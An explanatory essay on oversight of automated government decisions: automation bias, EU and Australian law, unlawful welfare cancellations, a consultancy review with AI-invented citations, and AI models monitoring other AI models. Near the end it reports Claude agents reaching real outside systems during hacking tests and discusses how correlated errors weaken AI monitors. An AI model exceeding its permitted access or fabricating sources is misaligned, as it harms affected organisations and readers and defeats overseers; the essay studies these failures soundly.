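People miss so many errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A reviewer who sees the flag first may search the file for whatever caused it. Disagreeing with the flag is also often more work, because it requires a written explanation rather than one click. Officials also have an incentive to approve accusations, since they may have to answer for clearing a real fraudster but can say they followed the system if they approve a false accusation.

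Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them, because they follow the software's bad advice and override its good advice, and explanations of the software don't reliably help. In his view, the policies also do harm by making faulty software look acceptable and shifting the blame for its mistakes to frontline staff. Green would require agencies to show evidence in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit both for public approval.

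Newer experiments mostly support his pessimism about reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases with bad advice by about 28 points on average. The sample is small and diagnosis isn't benefit work, but the participants were trained professionals who knew the software could be wrong.

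*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, looked at bias instead of plain error. In it, 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some saw advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. This result gives cities like Amsterdam less reason to hope that caseworkers will catch an unfair model's mistakes. A caseworker sees one file at a time, and unfairness between groups usually shows only across hundreds of files.

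Extra work can also make reviewers less likely to reject an AI's mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to point them out. An agency that makes staff fill in a form for every override should expect the same effect.

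### When review does work

Defenders of human review can answer that most of these reviewers had little to go on besides the machine's suggestion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had more information. These workers use a software risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which the fault hadn't affected in the same way. The payroll check in the UK child benefit pilot helped for a similar reason.

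So review seems to help when the reviewer has enough time, has information from outside the system, and can easily change the result. Green's objection still matters because governments tend to require a human reviewer but not these conditions, which are expensive. But the evidence doesn't support his view that people can't do the job, since the hotline workers did it reasonably well.

An agency could measure how well its reviewers catch false flags. At the imaginary agency, about 73% of flags are wrong, so good reviewers should reject most of them. If they reject only 10%, they approve at least 42,300 false accusations, even if every rejection is correct. An agency that doesn't know what share of its flags are correct could mix 200 old flags that it has already proved wrong into the reviewers' normal work, without telling them which ones, and count how many they reject.

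### Europe's right to a human decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision.

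The third exception matters most for oversight bodies, because governments can write the laws it requires. The regulation's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may allow fully automated decisions. Such a law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article doesn't list them.

The word "solely" creates another gap, since an agency might escape the rule by having an official formally approve each decision. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Similarly, under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". HMRC claimed that it hadn't automated its child benefit suspensions because a member of staff decided each one, but that claim could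 be disputed under the Act's test.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a gap in responsibility for automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a credit score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to answer for the result, because the bank could have said that a human made the decision.

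The same reasoning could apply to a welfare office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score, and it would help answer the question the Dutch court left open in the SyRI case. But that reasoning leaves "strongly" undefined, and a score that leads only to a request for documents may not affect anyone seriously enough to count. An office could also argue that its staff often disagree with the score, which would give it a reason to keep records of their overrides.

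A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract of €10 a month and wanted to know why. The court said that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula wasn't enough. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or judge, who would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The ruling is a considerable advance for anyone who faces a secret risk model like SyRI's.

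### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Public authorities must assign oversight to staff who have the training and power to do it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. As written, these rules meet much of Green's complaint, but they don't require an authority to show by experiment that its reviewers catch errors.

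These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a benefit claimant in the EU has to rely on the GDPR and national law.

Two gaps in the EU AI Act will remain after 2027. Its preamble says that AI for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement, so much of the software that selects people for audits may escape the strictest duties. Its definition of AI also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside that definition, and MiDAS might have too.

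### The Australian tool that nobody could overrule

Australia's main dispute of 2026 was about care for older people rather than suspected fraud, but it tested what happens to human review when the law removes the power to override results. It concerned the Integrated Assessment Tool, the home-care program that Chaney had criticised because assessors couldn't change its results. The government made the tool mandatory in November 2025. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), describes a rules-based algorithm that sorts people into funding levels. A separate algorithm sets their priority for help at home.

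In *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (Wallace, 2026), three disability groups argue that if staff have to rely on a computer's output, the computer is replacing their decision rather than assisting it. That seems right, and it closely fits this tool. A trained person meets each applicant, so the process looks human, but her judgement affects the result only where the form lets her record it.

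Aged Care Insite reports that the tool combines 11 established questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and argues that the errors compound. They might also partly cancel out. The article's stronger point is that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the services people need.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026. Some came from people whom the tool had placed at a lower level of support even though their health had worsened. Aged Care Guide gives figures for 541 requests, apparently from the same process.

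| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Reviewer confirmed the result | 92 |
| Reviewer varied the result or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the results they ruled on, almost the same as the reversal rate that Eldridge's lawyers cited fifty years earlier. Both figures are limited because they cover only people who asked for a review and persisted. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if that pace has continued, fewer than 1% of people asked for a review. The rest may have been content, too ill to object, or unaware that they could.

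More people may soon contest automated accusations, because a chatbot can draft an appeal in a minute. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have already greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Easier appeals help people who would otherwise have given up, but each appeal will get less attention if governments don't hire more reviewers.

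### What the Ombudsman found

On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the tool unreasonably and hadn't complied with the Robodebt commission's two recommendations on automation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information didn't adequately explain how an assessor's entries led to a result, and he called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published details of the funding algorithm earlier that month, but it wasn't clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce a result.

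The parties also disagree about testing. Aged Care Guide reports evidence given to a Senate hearing that the department never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and says the 200,000 later assessments informed changes to the algorithm. Both accounts could be true, because the Ombudsman noted that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and an earlier law. He didn't test how often the results are wrong either, so nobody outside the department, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows the error rate.

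The government's defence has some merit. Money for aged care is limited, and a standard calculation treats two people with the same needs alike, while assessors may be generous in one town and strict in the next. But letting assessors override the algorithm wouldn't have to bring back that inconsistency. The department could require a reason for each override, compare override rates between regions, and have a second assessor check a sample. It would also learn where the algorithm fails. If assessors kept overruling it for people with early dementia, for example, the department would know to check the rules for dementia.

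### Where the Australian bills stand

Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. It would also require assessment notices to explain how the department used the tool, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment, according to HelloCare (2026). The Senate passed the bill, but the lower house had not done so by July. The bill seems to have made no progress since, because the Ombudsman was still recommending such a law in October. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported on 26 November that a parliamentary committee had also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms.

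The government has offered a narrower fix, a review route for exceptional circumstances that it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year. Chaney complained in The Medical Republic that the government's fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". If reviewers read that phrase strictly, they will exclude the borderline cases where an experienced assessor's judgement is most useful.

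Disability support has moved towards more automation. A bill to cut the cost of the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, became law on 20 August 2026, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026). The law lets computer systems make "evaluative determinations". iTnews quotes the definition, which covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

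A tax case may explain this strange wording. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive his interest charges. The Federal Court held, by two votes to one, that the letter wasn't a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. If a decision requires a mind, an agency can't automate decisions that involve judgement unless a law treats the computer's output as if a person had produced it. The new definition seems to do this. It may at least let people show that a decision was made, but it also permits the kind of automation that Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher warned against.

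In June, Santow and Sacher wrote for UTS that the bill would remove the usual internal review by a more senior officer for automated decisions. The agency's chief executive could choose to step in instead. They note that where immigration law has replaced review with such a power, officials use it only in highly exceptional cases. Weisenberger writes that the new law removes the right of appeal altogether. Santow's claim that automated decisions will be harder to review is more cautious and probably safer to rely on. Either way, a person who thinks an automated decision got her disability wrong now depends more on an official's willingness to step in.

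Chaney's own bill, which would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, hasn't advanced since she introduced it on 7 September, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), on an independent legislation-tracking site. In July the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, but it hasn't yet introduced a bill. So Parliament has expanded automation in disability support before settling the general safeguards.

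### Four agencies out of 23

People can't contest an automated decision if they don't know that it was automated. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. None had published a policy on automation, and the four that disclosed it weren't clear about how they used it.

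Authority to automate doesn't prove use, so the 19 agencies that disclosed no automation weren't necessarily hiding it. The commissioner's staff looked for outside evidence, such as news articles and independent reviews, and found that two of the 19 were probably automating decisions without saying so. Four of the six agencies known or likely to automate decisions had therefore disclosed it. The staff found no evidence either way for the other 17 and didn't ask them. As a result, an outsider can't tell whether an agency that discloses nothing is automating decisions.

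A little-known provision of Australia's Freedom of Information Act already bars agencies from disadvantaging people by applying an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. The commissioner thinks that the duty to publish such rules covers automated systems. The provision might have helped Robodebt's recipients, who could have kept their payslips if they had known that Centrelink would later average their income.

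From 10 December 2026, agencies and many companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes or substantially shapes, and what personal information it uses, as Mondaq explains. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* adds that this duty may apply to ordinary software, and to cases where a person makes the final decision, so it would cover simple programs that the EU's AI Act does not. But a privacy policy describes an agency's practices in general, so a pensioner couldn't learn from it that a program had decided her case, or which of her answers lowered the result.

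## Whether anyone notices when the system fails

Agencies depend heavily on complaints and appeals to learn that their software is wrong, but a pensioner who doesn't know that a program decided her case can't report a fault in it. Some faults do come to light because somebody objects, and defenders of automated oversight tend to assume that all serious ones eventually will. But other faults are silent failures, which produce wrong results without setting off any alarm, so an agency can run a faulty system for years believing that it works.

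### Why faults stay hidden

People who get away with breaking the rules have no reason to report that the system missed them. If a tax office's program never selects window cleaners who take cash, for example, the ones who cheat will keep quiet. The office finds out who cheated only by investigating, so its files will contain no examples of window cleaners who cheat, and a new version of the program trained on those files will miss them too.

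False accusations are easier to notice, but the accused may decide that objecting isn't worth it. If an agency wrongly bills a man £80, and he would lose £100 in wages by spending a day disputing it, he saves money by paying. The agency then records the debt as recovered and, as with Robodebt, nothing in its files distinguishes him from someone who owed the money.

An agency can also test its software directly, but the testers have to know the right answer. They often take it from the business rules, the written instructions that programmers follow to build the system. If those rules misstate the law, or Parliament has since changed it, the software can pass every test and still break the law. This happened in Australia's welfare system a few years after Robodebt.

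### One word in an Australian law

Australians on unemployment benefit have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and do other tasks, which the government calls mutual obligations. Since July 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the system. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, decides on the financial penalties, and contractors deal with most job seekers.

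A job seeker who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit. If she gets five demerits and is assessed as capable of meeting her obligations, she enters the "penalty zone". Her next failure costs her one week's benefit, and the second costs two weeks'. After a third, she loses the benefit and has to apply again and wait four weeks for any money.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what went wrong. The law used to say that if a job seeker persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse, the government "must" cancel their benefit. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so an official who found no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether cancelling the benefit was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, the job seeker had missed a morning appointment but turned up later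 that day.

The software stayed the same. An official at Services Australia still decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse, and if the official recorded that she didn't, the system cancelled her benefit at once. So a person took part in every case, but the system gave officials no opportunity to consider whether to cancel. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, the system cancelled benefits 985 times, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman found that these cancellations were unlawful.

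The statistics would not have looked odd. Monitoring is often designed to detect sudden changes, but the fault here was that the system stayed the same after the law changed. There were also only about 36 cancellations a month, in a programme that covered roughly 700,000 people in 2025. A job seeker could argue that she had an excuse, but she was unlikely to know that the official should also have considered other factors.

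### What each team thought the other knew

DEWR's policy staff, who had asked for the amendment, thought it would bring the law closer to existing practice, so they planned no changes to the system. They assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automatic cancellations worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment. DEWR later said the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

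Services Australia came close to catching the problem. In April 2021, a month before the bill reached Parliament, its staff asked what removing "must" would mean and said a meeting with DEWR was "critically important". The two agencies met within four days. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes, and that it understood Services Australia would not be affected. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia reached that view, and no sign that it raised the question again.

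DEWR has a partial defence, because the government's official explanation of the bill also said processes would stay the same. But the same document described a broad new discretion, and Parliament put that discretion into law.

### Why the quality checks passed it

DEWR reviewed job seekers' demerits, trained decision-makers and tested the software against the business rules before each release. The Ombudsman could not establish that these tests also checked the software against the law.

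Services Australia checked whether the legislation supported individual decisions, and a team investigated cases with very bad outcomes for a customer. The Ombudsman thought neither would have found the fault, because the agency believed automatic cancellation was lawful. Checkers who shared this belief would have marked each cancellation as correct.

The Act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue a "digital protections framework", a set of rules to make online employment services fair and transparent. A draft required quality checks on the design of automated processes. After the Robodebt commission reported, DEWR postponed the framework so that it would match a planned government-wide one. Parliament had set no deadline, and there was still no framework when the Ombudsman reported more than three years later.

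### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice. It received a draft of the advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. At the average rate, the system would have cancelled about 350 benefits between the first warning and the pause, more than 100 of them after the draft arrived.

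The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but thought it should have acted without delay once it had the draft. In his view, the department passed the risk to job seekers. A pause would have been cheap. DEWR later paid compensation averaging about A$1,450 per person, so leaving 350 benefits in place would have cost roughly A$500,000, even if every cancellation had turned out to be lawful.

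DEWR made no announcement when it paused the cancellations, and it told the Ombudsman only in late November 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), his second report on the system, mentions a February 2025 letter in which Services Australia still warned of a cancellation that could no longer happen.

After the July pause, the system wrongly cancelled another 45 people's benefits. Those cancellations came under a different section of the law, for people who don't get back in touch after a suspension, and DEWR didn't pause cancellations under that section until 24 September 2024.

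### Six years of faults in one system

The Ombudsman's chronology lists several other faults in the same software.

| Fault | Began | Found | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stayed in the penalty zone too long | July 2018 | April 2020 | 1,165, including a later version of the fault |
| People entered the penalty zone before their assessment was complete | July 2018 | May 2024 | 88 |
| People had two days too few to get back in touch | December 2020 | September 2024 | Unsettled |
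| Benefits stopped without the decision that the law required | April 2022 | September 2023 | 964 |
| People stayed in the penalty zone after staff removed a demerit | With the repair of earlier faults | February 2024 | 73 |

DEWR's regular checks found the last of these faults, but the chronology doesn't attribute the discovery of any of them to a job seeker's complaint. The two-day error lasted almost four years, and DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* says staff discovered it while changing the system.

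That error may have affected far more people than the others. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) cites an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a welfare rights group, that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. It also reports more than 80,000 such cancellations in one year. At that rate, there would have been about 300,000 between December 2020 and September 2024, so the estimate seems to count nearly everyone whose payment stopped under the faulty calculation. Many of them might have missed the correct deadline too.

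### What DEWR has repaired

By December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received a total of about A$873,000. DEWR intended to compensate only those who would have kept their benefit if an official had made the decision lawfully. Its own review therefore implies that the missing step would have changed the result in about two thirds of cases.

The Ombudsman called this approach unfair because people who wanted more had to find evidence about events up to three years old, even though the government had made the mistake. He also found that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, compared with 16% of those using the employment service.

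The government set aside money in December 2025 for officials to take over key decisions. In August 2026 the department's new secretary set out a timetable (Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). If the system passed its tests, cancellations for people who don't get back in touch and suspensions for refusing work would resume on 26 October. DEWR would also invite people to claim compensation. DEWR reports that both penalties resumed that day, after it had corrected the dates and rewritten the notices.

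The cancellations that Parliament made discretionary in 2022 remain paused until early 2027. The digital protections framework is still a draft, and DEWR is considering comments on it. Welfare groups on DEWR's advisory panel objected to restarting any penalties without the framework, and said the department had not shown that its decisions would now be lawful.

### A review with invented sources

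In December 2024, DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000 to examine whether the system worked as intended. Deloitte's staff compared the system's code with the law and DEWR's policies. They reported that the system had become unstable and didn't match the law's intent, and that they could give no assurance about its decisions. In his August 2025 report, the Ombudsman wrote that this review should serve as a "confirmatory call to action". About two weeks later, a journalist asked DEWR about academic works that Deloitte's review cited but that did not exist.

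Chris Rudge, who studies welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the errors in Deloitte's report. It credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, outside her field. He said the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (quoted in Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*; the figure is in US dollars).

Crawford confirmed that she had written neither of the two books the review attributed to her, according to letters that DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law. The review also gave a false title for an article by Terry Carney, the law professor who had ruled against Robodebt. It cited the article to support modular software design, although Carney argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

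The review also quoted a judge in Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that the review misspelt the judge's name and attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. The invented passage said that a decision-maker needs evidence that a debt exists, which is close to what the real order meant. False quotations like this are easy to miss because they agree with what readers already know.

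Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). Shortly before issuing the review, its staff had used language models to shorten a summary of the Amato case. They had also given the models their list of sources and had them complete and format the draft citations. A language model can produce a convincing citation even when the source doesn't exist. The staff checked the output but corrected only some of the mistakes.

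DEWR had checked the footnotes too. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final version, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. A made-up book with no link would pass that check. Like the tests of the benefit software, the check compared the document with rules about its form, not with outside evidence. DEWR looked up the sources one by one only after the journalist's questions, and it marked several as "unable to find".

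### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte says the corrections don't affect its findings or recommendations. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", and the department has continued to act on the review. But its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, had privately warned Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis". She also disputed Deloitte's statement that it had told DEWR what caused the errors, saying nobody had mentioned AI.

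Deloitte apologised and repaid about A$98,000. In December 2025 the partner responsible was leaving the firm, and the finance department was checking Deloitte's other government work, according to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a blog post reproducing an Australian Financial Review story. The corrections were incomplete, since DEWR replaced the review again in February 2026.

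Deloitte's main conclusion is probably right. The Ombudsman, drawing on the legislation and DEWR's own answers, also found that the software didn't follow the law. But the known mistakes were the easiest to find, since anyone can look for a book in a library catalogue. Deloitte also used a language model, with DEWR's consent, to analyse the system's code, and an outsider would need the code to check that work. The published letters give no error rate for the analysis.

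### How a random sample exposes what a tool misses

An agency that wants to know what its software misses has to check cases the software passed, and how it chooses them matters a great deal. Suppose the imaginary welfare agency's tool again flags 67,000 of a million claims, 18,000 of them correctly, but now misses 12,000 wrong claims instead of 2,000. Most of the missed claims come from people who work for cash. No payroll or bank record conflicts with what these people say, so their claims get very low risk scores.

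The agency's managers expect any wrong claims the system missed to score just below the threshold for a flag, so they have staff check the 5,000 unflagged claims with the highest scores. The staff find ten wrong ones. A sceptical colleague suggests checking a random sample of 5,000 from all 933,000 unflagged claims.

| | Highest-scoring unflagged claims | Random unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 5,000 | 5,000 |
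| Wrong claims found | 10 | 64 |
| Estimate of all missed claims | At most 1,900 | About 12,000 |
| Estimated share of wrong claims that the tool catches | At least 90% | About 60% |

The managers' estimate is wrong because it assumes that low-scoring claims are safer, which is what they needed to test. The random sample doesn't depend on the score. Allowing for chance, it puts the share of wrong claims that the tool catches between about 55% and 67%. A sample of 500 would include only about six wrong claims, which would widen that range to about 42% to 81%.

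Random audits find only what auditors can recognise. If auditors detected half of the cash workers' wrong claims and half of the other wrong claims, the agency would estimate that it had missed 6,000 wrong claims and caught 75%. Random audits can also miss rare faults. A random sample of 5,000 of the 700,000 people in Australia's programme would more often than not have missed all 88 who entered the penalty zone too early.

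A random sample of the unlawful cancellations also would not have helped if the auditors had used the same business rules as everyone else. All 985 had the same defect, so an auditor could have found it by reading a single file alongside the current Act.

### Planting cases with known answers

An agency can test for rare faults by running invented cases through the software. DEWR could have created two job seekers in a test copy of the system, each with a third failure in the penalty zone and no reasonable excuse. One would have ignored her appointment, and the other would have arrived four hours late. A tester who tried to record that the late one should keep her benefit would have discovered on the day the new law began, without harming anyone, that the system didn't allow it.

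But the tester would have had to know about the new law. Someone who wrote the expected results from the old business rules would have marked both cancellations as correct. Invented cases also cover only what the tester thinks of. If the imaginary agency built its test from wrong claims it had caught in the past, the test would include hardly any cash workers, and the tool would appear to catch 90% of wrong claims.

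The agency can also use invented cases to test its staff by secretly mixing them into real work. It could do the same with old flags that it has proved wrong.

### Learning from overturned decisions

An agency that tracks which decisions reviewers overturn can check whether they cluster, for example in one office, under one rule or in one month. In his second report, the Ombudsman found that reviewers overturned many of the contractors' decisions, and he recommended that DEWR study the pattern and tell the contractors about it.

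The reasons may be more useful than the rate. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia often found that job seekers weren't capable of meeting their obligations, and in 61% of those findings the reason was information the job seeker had newly disclosed. That suggests a problem with the contractors' interviews or records, which a programmer could do little to fix.

These figures leave out people who never appeal. The figures also depend on reviewers asking the right question. An internal reviewer who believed that cancellation was automatic would have upheld it, and the agency would have counted that as evidence that the system worked. Even a correct ruling may change nothing if the agency treats it as an isolated case, as Centrelink did when it lost tribunal hearings over Robodebt.

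### Starting from the law, and letting outsiders in

The Ombudsman's guidance says that testing should start from the legislation, be repeated whenever an agency modifies the system, and continue for as long as the system runs. The 2022 change suggests that agencies should also retest whenever the law changes, since DEWR didn't modify the system and so had no occasion to retest it. An agency could list the section that authorises each automated step, so that when a section is amended, staff can see which steps to recheck.

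DEWR and Services Australia have since agreed who does what when they prepare legislation, and they are mapping the processes that can affect a person's payment. This should make another misunderstanding between teams less likely. But testing a system against the law requires someone to decide what the law means. DEWR is satisfied that the penalties it restarted in October are lawful, but the welfare groups on its panel aren't convinced.

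People outside the agency are less likely to share its assumptions. Lawyers working on another matter found the unlawful cancellations, and a reader with no connection to the project found the invented books. Both discoveries depended partly on luck. An agency could rely less on luck by giving independent testers a copy of the software filled with data on fictional claimants, so that no real person's records are revealed.

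An agency has some reason to keep its fraud indicators secret, but much less reason to hide how it applies a penalty described in law. Access alone isn't enough, since Deloitte had plenty of it. An outsider could check the review because DEWR published it with its footnotes.

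## When AI systems check other AI systems

Outside testers are useful because they probably don't share the assumptions of the people who built the system. That advantage may disappear when the tester and the system are both language models trained on much the same text. Danielsson and Uthemann warn about a bank and a regulator buying the same AI, and their warning could therefore also apply when the two buy different AIs. Defenders of AI checkers answer that even one with blind spots can read far more than any human team.

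### Regulators, banks and AI developers in 2026

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, handles a billion rows of data a day. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. The FCA is also preparing to check money laundering controls at about 60,000 businesses, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms it already regulates, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026).

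Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global in 2026, report that 30% of financial institutions had fully deployed generative AI, compared with 2% of supervisory authorities. Supervisors have few AI agents, and these mostly assist with low-risk work. One central bank uses an agent to identify high-risk areas at the firms it supervises and suggest next steps to human analysts, which cut a review from a week to less than a day. But 54% of the authorities surveyed said they couldn't properly assess AI tools and models. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

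In finance, it is still rare for one AI agent to police another, but AI developers already depend on this. They use other models to monitor the agents that work inside their companies. These monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are now the main oversight of such agents, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also describes this kind of monitoring as typical, but warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible are weakening.

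In 2026, Anthropic used its Claude models to check Claude on a very large scale. During tests of their hacking ability, Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts missed some. Staff came across these while preparing files for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them.

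Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The company also already knew about these four when it ran the search. And a search by Claude would be a poor way to discover any kind of misconduct that Claude consistently fails to recognise.

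### How much a second checker adds

Suppose a bank's compliance model and the regulator's model each miss 10% of breaches, and a breach escapes only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 1% of breaches escape (10% of 10%). But some breaches are harder to spot than others, and two models trained on similar data may tend to miss the same ones. Their errors would then be correlated, and more than 1% of breaches would escape.

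Let *p* be the share of breaches that each model misses. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two models always miss the same cases. The share that both miss is then

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With *p* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%.

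| Correlation | Breaches that both miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column matters most to a regulator, because the bank's own model will already have stopped the breaches it detected. At a correlation of 0.5, the regulator's model could catch 90% of breaches in a general test but only 45% of those that reach it in practice. An independent model that missed half of all breaches would do slightly better in practice.

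Correlated errors also make a second check less effective against false accusations. At the imaginary welfare agency, 27% of the tool's flags were right. An independent second check with the same error rates would have raised that share to about 87%. If the two checks' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the share would have risen only to about 40%, because the second check would have confirmed more than half of the 49,000 false flags.

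### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. In the collection of 71 models, pairs matched 60% of the time, while random guesses among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In the larger collection, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random guesses.

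Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as expected. But so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

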